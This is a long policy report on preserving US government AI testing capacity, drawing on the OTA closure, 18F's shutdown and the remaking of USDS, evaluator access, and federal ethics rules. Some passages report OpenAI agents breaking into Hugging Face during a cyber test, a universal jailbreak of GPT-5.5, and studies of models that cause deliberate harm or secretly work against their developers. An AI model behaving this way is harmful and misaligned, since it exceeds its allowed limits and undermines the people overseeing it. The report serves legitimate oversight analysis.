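Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so any later Congress could have reopened OTA by funding it. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic representative from New Jersey, tried repeatedly to get the money. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against an amendment that would have provided $2.5 million. The following year the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million, but the final spending law left it out.

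Meanwhile, GAO gradually took over part of OTA's work. In 2002, seven years after OTA closed, GAO produced the first substitute for an OTA report, a trial technology assessment requested by Congress on the use of biometrics at the border. In January 2019, more than 23 years after the closure, GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it to as many as 140 people, about the size of OTA's old permanent staff.

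The statute removed one step from OTA's revival, but not the difficult one. The sums were tiny by federal standards, so cost can't have been the main obstacle either. By 2018 most members of Congress had taken office after OTA closed and had no experience of what it offered. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reviving OTA.

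That recommendation matters to the choice between staying and leaving. A substitute that works tolerably well weakens the case for paying to restore the original. If former officials built a good testing group outside government, a future Congress might decide that the group was enough, even though it lacked the Center's clearances and its right to see unreleased models.

The comparison has limits. OTA served Congress, so a hostile majority there could end it without the president starting the process. The White House could also protect the Center, and the administration is currently asking for it to grow. AI is also much more prominent than technology assessment was in 1995, so if the Center closed, a new government would probably notice the gap sooner.

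### What the new majorities can do from January 2027

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. That is enough to run every committee, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted.

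Appropriations give Democrats the most leverage. Trump could veto a separate bill about the Center with little consequence, but vetoing a large spending bill over one small office would risk shutting down part of the government. Democrats could use such a bill to set a minimum budget and staff size for the Center and to forbid the department to spend money on closing or moving it. Senate appropriators have already sought staffing protections for CISA in their proposal for 2027, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported in November.

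The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will be responsible for the budget for fiscal year 2029, which runs from October 2028 to September 2029 and covers the next inauguration. If it doesn't agree on that budget, it will probably pass a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding and conditions. A minimum budget written into the fiscal year 2028 act could therefore still be in force when a new president takes office.

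Hearings are easier because they need neither 60 Senate votes nor the president's signature. In 2026 Khanna could only write to Lutnick to ask about the unpublished reports. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena documents and call Commerce officials to testify. They can also ask GAO to audit the Center, which would give a later government an outside account of its staffing and methods. The administration can delay these steps by claiming executive privilege. Public hearings on a model's weaknesses might also expose company secrets or help attackers, but committees could take that evidence in private.

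Senators can also use a cruder tool, the hold, which delays votes on nominees. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, placed a hold on Trump's first nominee to run CISA to force the agency to release a report on telecommunications security. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* notes that the nominee withdrew in April and that Wyden was still waiting for the report in late October. The Center's director does not need Senate approval, so a senator would have to block some other Commerce nominee, and there is a fair chance that this wouldn't work either.

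A president keeps control of the Center's daily work whatever Congress does. Congress can pay for thirty testers, but it cannot make the president act on what they find. Trump's appointees can choose the Center's director, decide which models it tests first and tell staff not to publish unless a law says otherwise.

Democrats might also put their effort into other AI laws. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on subjects from data centers to workers' welfare, but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain. Some frontier safety bills would give the strongest powers to other agencies, and could become law without making the Center any safer. Under a proposal by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, the NSA would review powerful models before release.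 A bill by Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous systems shut down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Moving the office

Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed placing the office in the Department of Energy, War or State instead of Commerce, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. That goal can conflict with a tester's duty to report that a profitable model is dangerous.

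Energy has the best claim of the three because it has weapons scientists, classified facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But the Center's agreements with AI companies might need renegotiating, and companies may be more candid with NIST, which doesn't regulate them and has no weapons programme. Companies may also volunteer less to the Center under the plan for it to license auditors, since it would then oversee part of their regulation.

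Staff could also leave after any move, as they did after the Economic Research Service's, but transferring the office to another department without relocating anyone should lead to far fewer departures than moving it out of Washington.

The White House has already begun to bring the Center closer without a law. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months before the reported plan to move three of its senior officials, according to Reuters. This may get test results to decision-makers faster, but the next president may reorganise the White House within weeks. A statute placing the Center in NIST would not stop the White House from borrowing its leaders, but the office and its other testers would remain after they left.

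For a government that wants to resume testing quickly in 2029, the safest arrangement is probably to keep the office in NIST, establish it in statute, and give it a minimum budget and a formal duty to brief the White House. The study in the House bill could examine a move to the Department of Energy in the meantime. Moving the office in 2027 or 2028 would take much of the time its staff need for testing, and the new administration might want to move it again.

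## The end of 18F and the remaking of the US Digital Service in 2025

The US Digital Service and 18F were federal teams that repaired and built government software. Like the Center, they depended on the goodwill of the executive branch. In early 2025 the Trump administration based its cost-cutting campaign in the Digital Service, where 21 staff resigned together and others stayed. It also closed 18F overnight, and everyone still working there lost their job. The administration was recruiting technologists again before the end of the year, so it is possible to compare what those who stayed and those who left had preserved.

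### Two teams for repairing government software

President Barack Obama's administration founded 18F and the US Digital Service in 2014. The Digital Service followed the crash of HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans were supposed to buy health insurance. This White House team, mostly software engineers and product managers, helped agencies with critical projects. It improved the Social Security Administration's website and helped deliver free COVID-19 tests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025).

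18F belonged to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing, and took its name from the agency's address, 1800 F Street. It worked like a consultancy and charged other agencies for its time. By February 2025 the rate was $250 an hour, according to 18F's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025), the legal case former staff brought after the closure. GSA counted 455 projects in 18F's first ten years. One of the best known was Direct File, a free tax-filing website that 18F built with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

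18F also had a mixed record with auditors. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) reports that 18F broke federal rules in its early years and cost GSA more than it earned in fees. In 2023, GSA's inspector general found that 18F had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, a system for signing in to government websites. Still, Federal News Network thought the team had regained some of its customers' trust in roughly its last four years.

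### From the inauguration to the closure of 18F

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). His order also set up a temporary DOGE organisation within the service, to run until 4 July 2026, and left the older team in place.

The next day, according to a later letter from some of the staff, Musk's associates began interviewing the older team. The interviewers asked about political loyalty as well as technical skills, and several refused to identify themselves. NewsNation reported that the service dismissed about 40 people on 14 February. They had been working on systems behind Social Security, veterans' services and disaster relief. One of them, the engineer Jonathan Kamens, believed he had lost his job for publicly endorsing Kamala Harris for president, according to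 Michigan Public's *21 DOGE staffers resign, saying they won't help 'dismantle' public services* (2025).

On 25 February, 21 of their colleagues resigned in a joint letter to White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. They wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems, put Americans' data at risk or "dismantle critical public services". They also refused to "legitimize" DOGE's actions. Some people similarly worry that skilled testers who stay at the Center will lend legitimacy to the administration.

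The White House was glad to see them go. A spokesman, Harrison Fields, said that "leftover career bureaucrats who don't align with the President or DOGE" were not welcome.

At 18F, the conflict was over politics and access to data. On 31 January the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published an article calling the office "defiantly left-wing", and Musk reposted it with the word "Deleted". In February Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who now ran GSA's technology arm, asked for full access to its computer systems. According to the 18F appeal, staff objected that neither he nor the DOGE staff seeking the same access had completed the required security steps. A security officer told GSA staff to grant the access anyway.

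Late that month, managers moved 16 members of 18F to other jobs in GSA. Shedd told the others by email at 1:01 a.m. on Saturday 1 March that GSA was closing the office. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported about 85 dismissals, and Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reported about 90. GSA gave the dismissed staff 60 days' notice but placed them on leave and locked them out immediately, so they had no chance to hand over their projects properly.

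### The administration's reasons

In his email, Shedd called 18F "non-critical". He cited Trump's order for large staff cuts across the government and a GSA instruction to end "non-essential consulting", which the agency defined as work that only produces a report, research, coaching or an "artifact". GSA had also told its managers to cut spending by half.

The definition fits the guides and training that 18F produced, but not software such as Direct File. The savings are also doubtful. The former staff say that fees covered most of 18F's costs and that agencies wanted more help than it could provide. They have an interest in saying so, and the early audits are a reason to check their figures. But closing an office that earns fees also loses that income.

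Political hostility probably contributed to the end of 18F. Musk reposted a description of 18F as a "far left government computer office". The administration was entitled to set the office's priorities, but the staff's complaint about system access concerned federal security rules, which apply under any president.

### What happened to the projects

When 18F closed, it had agreed or was discussing work worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the 18F appeal. In Mehri & Skalet's *Fired Federal Tech Workers File Appeal with Merit Board*, the lawyers for the former staff say that 18F's work stopped, including work on the IRS tax site and the Pentagon's military voting programme. Neither document covers what the agencies did afterwards, and some may have hired contractors or used their own staff.

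GSA kept some of the expertise by reassigning the 16 people. The former staff said it also advertised jobs much like some it had abolished, within about a month of the layoff notices. FedScoop reported from Shedd's notes for a staff meeting that he planned to halve the rest of the technology arm and keep only work that was required by law or policy, considered critical, and made a priority by GSA's leaders. A legal mandate would therefore have helped 18F but might not have saved it.

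The older team's projects at the Digital Service continued, though someone familiar with the service told Nextgov/FCW that the departures would stop or disrupt some of them. Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026) found that the service was still doing largely the same kind of technology projects as before. In January 2026 the acting administrator, Amy Gleason, gave online passport renewals and veterans' benefits as examples of the past year's work. A former engineer there called the service "a different organization" that was taking credit for its predecessor's work.

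### Where the people went

By March 2026 many of 18F's former staff were working for state and local governments, nonprofits, startups and companies that build public-sector software, according to their anniversary statement, 18F (2026). Many were therefore still using their skills, but in separate organisations, so a later government that hired them back might still have to rebuild the team.

The former staff stayed in touch and made their case in public. They had a website running on the day of the closure, and in a letter there they noted that Shedd himself had called 18F "the gold standard" of its field. Willison quoted the letter in *18f.org*.

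In May 2025, five laid-off 18F employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, on behalf of about 80 colleagues. They argue that GSA had no valid reason for the layoffs, that Musk and other outsiders made the decision instead of GSA, and that GSA should have let them compete for similar jobs elsewhere in the agency. They also accuse GSA of retaliating against them for their perceived politics, their support for diversity programmes and their objections over data access. GSA has said it did not have to consider which employees had the strongest claim to stay because it was liquidating the whole unit.

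The appeal was still pending in March 2026. If it reaches the full board, the board may be unable to rule on it. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* found that the board had only two members, and that one had withdrawn from about 40 percent of workers' appeals against its judges' decisions. The other member cannot rule alone, so in those cases the judge's decision stands. Even if the former staff win, many will have settled into other jobs.

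The people who stayed at the Digital Service spent 2025 in a smaller team. That summer, the longer-serving staff and the temporary DOGE group hardly worked together, according to The Jackpot's *The U.S. DOGE Service Is Still Hiring*, a blog post that quotes Nextgov/FCW. This suggests that at least some of those who stayed could do ordinary technology work without taking part in the cuts, although the 21 who resigned in February could not have known that.

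The service had about 50 employees by November 2025, according to a summary of Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE no longer has 'centralized leadership' under White House tech team*. It grew to about 70 in January 2026 and 90 in April. At least 40 of those 90 must have joined since November, and probably more, because the standard term is two years. The service had recovered some of its size, but few of its staff may remember how it worked before 2025.

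### Hiring technologists again

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, launched the US Tech Force, a programme to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. According to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), only about 7 percent of federal workers are under 30. OPM presented the programme as part of Trump's plan for American leadership in AI.

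The Tech Force attracted plenty of interest, but it took nearly a year for half of the planned staff to start work. The figures in the table come from OPM officials, as reported by Nextgov/FCW and FedScoop.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | More than 35,000 people had expressed interest |
| April 2026 | OPM had sent agencies a pool of just over 700 vetted candidates |
| May 2026 | About 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
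| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| Late 2026, as the programme neared its first anniversary | About 500 at work |

OPM had tried to speed up hiring by screening candidates centrally and giving agencies shared lists to choose from, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. It also used a hiring authority that avoids the ordinary competition for federal jobs, as LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains, but recruits who needed security clearances still had to go through the normal process. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reported that the Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding for some of the delay. A GSA official blamed the legal preference for military veterans, and GSA temporarily put him on leave after he said so publicly.

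More than 16,500 people had left federal IT jobs since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. Even at its full size of a thousand recruits, the Tech Force would replace only about 6 percent of them, and many recruits would have less experience than the people they replaced.

The administration has also recruited through the National Design Studio, a White House team it set up in the summer of 2025 to improve government websites and physical spaces. Its head is Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb who had worked for DOGE. The studio was looking for designers and developers in December 2025, but it does not appear to have announced how many people it has hired or plans to hire.

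The US Digital Corps, an older programme that offers early-career technologists two-year fellowships in federal agencies, kept going throughout. Its largest class so far graduated in July 2026. Robles (2026) reports in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at the ceremony that the government "has starved for talent".

Because the administration kept the Digital Service open, it had one working team that could help it hire. *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the service's staff interviewed candidates for the Tech Force. The service also added about 40 people between November 2025 and April 2026, when Kupor was still unsure whether anyone in the Tech Force had started work. The service was already recruiting in the summer of 2025 and needed far fewer people, but this is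 still some evidence that an existing team can grow faster than a new programme can start.

Former staff may not want to return. NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* (2026) describes Molly Hardy, who lost her job at the National Endowment for the Humanities a year after the agency named her employee of the year. In 2026 the agency invited her to an interview, and she didn't take the job. She was not a technologist, but a testing office could face the same reluctance from people it had forced out.

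### Plans for a later government

Some former officials are preparing for a different president. Tech Viaduct is a group of technologists and public servants whose senior adviser, Mikey Dickerson, was the first head of the Digital Service. Government Executive's *These former government tech leaders are prepping day-one plans* (2026) reports that the group wants to change how the government buys technology, hires staff and oversees projects.

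The former USDS leaders behind a tech reform project hoped to produce their first recommendations by spring 2026 and have the White House adopt their plan by 2029 if a Democrat wins the presidency, according to *Former USDS Leaders Launch Tech Reform Project to Fix What DOGE Broke*. The project's advisers include Denis McDonough, who was Obama's chief of staff and Biden's secretary of veterans affairs. NOTUS's *Ex-Biden Officials Are Planning How to Build Back the Government Post-DOGE* describes how other former Biden officials have joined think-tank experts in proposing a new agency and changes to federal pay.

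These plans preserve knowledge that software alone does not contain, including which hiring and purchasing rules held up the work of Dickerson and his colleagues. A new president could begin changing those rules in the first week. But the plans do not supply people ready to do the work, and the Tech Force's slow start shows how long it can take to find them. Tech Viaduct would be more useful if it also kept a list of former staff willing to return.

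### Stayers, leavers and AI testers

Whether staff stayed or resigned seems to have had little influence on which team survived. The Digital Service remained open after 21 people resigned, probably because Trump's order had made it DOGE's official home. GSA closed 18F while most of its staff were still in their posts.

The Digital Service staff who stayed helped preserve its place in the White House and a set of live projects that newcomers could join. The 21 who resigned kept their independence and drew attention to the risks to government data, but they did not stop DOGE, and the service later hired other people. 18F's former staff have probably kept more of their old skills and habits than the remade service has. If a new president wanted digital services, the surviving office would be the faster place to start, and former staff could supply the experience it had lost.

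AI testers would find it harder than 18F's engineers to keep up their skills outside government. A former 18F engineer can join a state government and work on a benefits website much like a federal one without a technology company's permission, but a former tester can examine an unreleased model only if the developer trusts their new employer with it.

Secrecy also makes a tester's experience harder to pass on. 18F worked openly with its customers, so former staff can show a new employer what they built and explain how. But a tester who leaves the Center may be unable to discuss confidential or classified work, even with someone who wants to rebuild the office.

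A later government might try to rebuild the Center the way OPM built the Tech Force, but that would create a conflict of interest, because Tech Force recruits may keep their shares in technology companies and the programme's partners include OpenAI and xAI. Kupor said he was not worried about the ethics issues, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Keeping shares may be acceptable for someone modernising a payroll system, but a tester should not own shares in the company whose model they are judging.

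Hiring delays would also do more damage in AI testing. If a new president started a similar programme on 20 January 2029 and it moved at the Tech Force's speed, the first ten people would start work around June. A passport website could probably wait that long for an upgrade, but AI companies might release several new models in that time, and the government would have missed its chance to test them before release.

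## Moving to AI companies and independent evaluators

A tester who leaves the Center for an AI company can get far more computing power and much better pay. One who joins an independent evaluator can publish findings about American models, which a sidelined office can't offer. But in either job, the company that built a model decides how much of it a tester may see.

### Who has moved

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year to lead its work on "beneficial deployments", such as helping schools and nonprofits use its models. Kelly is a lawyer who had advised Biden's White House on economic policy. The government lost her experience in setting up the office and negotiating with AI companies, but she was not one of its hands-on testers. Conrad Stosz, who had led policy work at the office, became head of governance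 at Transluce, a nonprofit that develops ways to examine AI models.

People have also moved into the office from the same small field. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reported in April 2024 that Paul Christiano, one of the five, had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI. METR began as the center's evaluation team.

A few cases can't show where most of the staff went. Engineers' moves, unlike directors', usually don't make the news, and nobody appears to have published a count. Universities are a natural destination too, since two of the five leaders in FedScoop's report came from them.

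### Access and freedom to publish

An AI company's staff can study a model throughout its training, but they need permission to discuss their findings with outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

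Independent evaluators have more freedom to publish. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. For a report in May on the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

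The table compares two government offices with two independent evaluators, as they stood in late 2026.

| | The Center | UK AISI | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Budget for fewer than 30 | More than three times the Center's | Six inside Anthropic, others elsewhere | Six inside OpenAI for four months |
| Access to models | Unreleased models, often with weakened safeguards | Unreleased models and their safeguards | Similar to an employee's at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Selected models and training records at OpenAI |
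| Classified information | Through other agencies on its taskforce | Through British security agencies | None announced | None announced |
| Publication | Restricted by the White House | Publishes many results | Publishes after company redactions | Publishes after company redactions |

All four depend on the companies' consent, except when they test open-weight models. Even AISI, a government body, ran into this limit with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

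### What outside evaluators found in 2026

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automating AI research were low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. Part of the case relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The investigators had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

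METR's longest study of a single company came out in November. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They reviewed test scores for unreleased models and data on staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

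Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would help competitors go faster.

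Even so, METR could publicly disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A government would want to know that, and someone without access to Anthropic's internal data could hardly have found it out.

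### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Each company agreed to put controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. The accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

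The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, the target date for the first board committee meetings.

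Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than this before the accord. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access".

By mid-October, six METR staff had office space and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally protected material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes a lower tier of access, under which evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical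 and biological weapons, is in that tier.

OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo must either independently confirm anything it learns from employees or get OpenAI to attest to it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships,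 according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Whether the demand helps a later government

The accord gives former officials more places to use their expertise, but makes it harder for the Center to keep its staff. If each of the six signatories wanted a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, more than the Center's whole budget can pay for.

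Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each would spend an average of at least $200 million a year, twenty times the Center's appropriation, though much of it will probably go to other safety work. AP did not report where the Center's departing staff went, so it is too early to blame the evaluators for the departures.

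Much of the new work also differs from the Center's. METR and Apollo mainly study whether models misbehave and whether companies would notice. Experience in this work would be useful to a government worried about AI agents, but it doesn't replace experience in testing whether a model can help make a weapon. SecureBio's work in biology is closer to the Center's, though SecureBio has less access.

Evaluators can't take everything they learn to a new employer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works under binding confidentiality agreements, and that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. A later government that hired a member of this team would gain a skilled tester but not the confidential evidence that person had seen. It might do better to pay the whole team to test a new model, provided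 the developer agreed.

### Whether company ties spoil a tester

Some people think a tester who has depended on AI companies can't be trusted to judge them for the government. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies needs their goodwill to get access to their next models. Paid work creates a more obvious conflict. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include having no stake in the company and not depending on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

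The opposing view is that testers who keep away from the companies lose their skills, because the companies have the newest models months before the public does. METR has shown that testers can work somewhat closely with a company and still criticize it. It publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, and Anthropic gave it deeper access in October. This is only one case, and Anthropic was under heavy pressure to look open at the time.

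Testers can stay near the frontier without joining a company, as AISI's staff have shown. For former American officials, who no longer have the Center's agreements, an evaluator that refuses company money is probably the best compromise between staying current and staying independent. A later government could reduce the remaining risk by having someone else check these officials' first assessments of any company they had worked closely with.

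### Returning to a government job

Anyone who returns to government from an AI company will probably take a large pay cut. Title 5, section 5304 of the US Code caps pay on the ordinary civil-service scale at just under $200,000 in 2026. Only the special hiring authority for technical experts allows more. A former employer can't make up the difference, because section 209 of the federal criminal code bars outsiders from paying officials for their government work.

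Shares can be a bigger obstacle. Section 208 of the same code makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. An agency can waive the rule if the interest is too small to affect the official's judgement, and ethics regulations exempt up to $15,000 in shares of a publicly traded company involved in the matter. Officials with larger holdings can keep them if they stay off matters that affect the company, but in practice a tester would have to sell, because the Center has little use for one who can't examine a leading developer's models.

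Section 1043 of the tax code lets officials who must sell shares because of ethics rules postpone capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. A tester who sells shares for $2 million that originally cost $200,000 could postpone a tax bill of about $428,000 at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent. Officials need a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale, and they miss out on any later rise in the share price. They may also struggle to find a buyer quickly if the company is not publicly traded.

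Selling the shares does not end the conflict of interest with a former employer. Under a federal ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, officials should normally stay out of matters involving a company they worked for in the past year. A tester who moved from Anthropic to the Center on 20 January 2029 would probably need the agency's permission to test Claude before 20 January 2030. The period is two years if the company gave the official a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning about the government job.

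People returning from a nonprofit evaluator face fewer of these problems. They have no company shares to sell, and their former employer is not usually a party when the Center tests a model. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets a qualifying nonprofit lend an employee to an agency for two years, extendable by two more, while continuing to pay the salary. AI companies can't use this arrangement. A new administration could therefore borrow several experienced testers from nonprofits early in 2029 while it recruited permanent staff, as long as the borrowed testers stayed out of decisions that affected their nonprofit's finances.

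### Contact with the old office

The conflict-of-interest rules apply even before an official leaves. Section 208 treats a prospective employer's financial interests like the official's own, so a tester negotiating a job with OpenAI must stop working on its models. In an office as small as the Center, two or three such negotiations could hold up an evaluation.

After officials leave, section 207 of the criminal code limits how far they can try to influence the government for someone else:

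- They may never contact the government about a specific contract, investigation or similar matter in which they took a substantial part.
- For two years, the same ban covers specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year, even if they did not work on them.
- For one year, senior officials may not contact their old agency on behalf of anyone else to seek official action.

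Kelly directed the AI Safety Institute when it signed its first testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024. If she took a substantial part in that agreement, she is permanently barred from representing Anthropic to the government about it, though she can work for the company on other things. Most testers on ordinary civil-service pay earn too little for the one-year ban to apply.

The law also has an exception that lets former officials contact the government solely to provide scientific or technical information, if they follow procedures the agency accepts. A former government tester now at METR could use it to send the Center a new test or explain a puzzling result, but not to lobby for a contract. Officials should ask the Commerce Department's ethics lawyers about the procedures before leaving.

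## Think tanks as a source of staff for new administrations

A think tank can offer a former tester a way back into government, though not early access to new models, as METR can, or a salary like OpenAI's. Several presidents have filled senior posts with people who spent their years out of power at a friendly think tank, and have used plans those people wrote there. But nearly all of these were political posts, and the Center's testers are mainly career officials.

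### How a government in waiting works

An incoming president has more than 4,000 appointed posts to fill, according to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump’s second-term staffing record* (2026), and about eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration. A president-elect who starts looking for people in November will still have many empty posts months after taking office.

A think tank can do much of this work in advance. It pays experts who have lost government jobs, which keeps them in Washington and working on policy. These experts draft orders, budgets and proposals for new officials to use in their first weeks. The think tank also lists people willing to serve and checks their backgrounds. After the election, some of its staff join the transition team, the group that prepares the new president's appointments and first decisions.

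Think tank salaries can be generous. ABC News' *How Trump's 'cabinet in waiting' has lived up to its reputation* (2025) found that the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which veterans of Trump's first administration founded in 2021, had paid nearly $2.6 million to people about to join his second. Its president, Brooke Rollins, earned more than $1 million there in 2024 and then became agriculture secretary.

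### The Heritage Foundation in 1981

The best-known early example is *Mandate for Leadership*, a plan for the whole executive branch that the conservative Heritage Foundation prepared for Ronald Reagan. It ran to 3,000 pages in 20 volumes and contained about 2,000 recommendations. Many of its writers had other jobs. The education section, for example, began in the summer of 1980 with meetings between a Senate aide and ten colleagues, most of whom also worked for Republican members of Congress.

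White (1981), in *Power, Visibility Come To Heritage Foundation*, reported that the book had 250 contributors and cost $100,000, which Heritage would have lost if Reagan had been defeated. Heritage also gave Reagan the résumés of many job candidates, including some of the book's contributors. Fourteen of its staff served on his transition teams, and one of its vice presidents worked temporarily in the White House personnel office.

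Within a year, three of the education chapter's nine contributors were officials in the Education Department. The book's editor, Charles Heatherly, was executive secretary to the education secretary, according to Education Week (1981). Heritage's first-year review counted action on 17 of its 29 education proposals. Heritage was less satisfied with other departments and mainly blamed late appointments and officials who did not share Reagan's goals, White (1981) reported in *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank*. Heritage had an interest in blaming personnel rather than its own proposals. Even in education, the new officials did not abolish the department, which was the contributors' main goal and required a vote in Congress.

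The figures for how much of the book Reagan adopted come from the Heritage Foundation and its associates. Heritage has claimed that he adopted nearly half of the proposals in his first year. Its *Reagan and Heritage* claims that the administration "adopted or attempted" nearly two-thirds over its two terms. Lee Edwards, a historian at Heritage, gave Time an estimate of about 60 percent, including proposals adopted only in part. Because the two-thirds figure includes failed attempts, these figures are better evidence of influence than of results.

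### Two Democratic think tanks in 2008 and 2009

John Podesta, a former chief of staff to President Bill Clinton, founded the Center for American Progress (CAP) in 2003 as a liberal answer to Heritage. Crowley wrote in *The Shadow President* that CAP gave Democrats "gainful employment and a public platform" while their party was out of power. By late 2008, CAP had about 100 staff and a $26 million budget.

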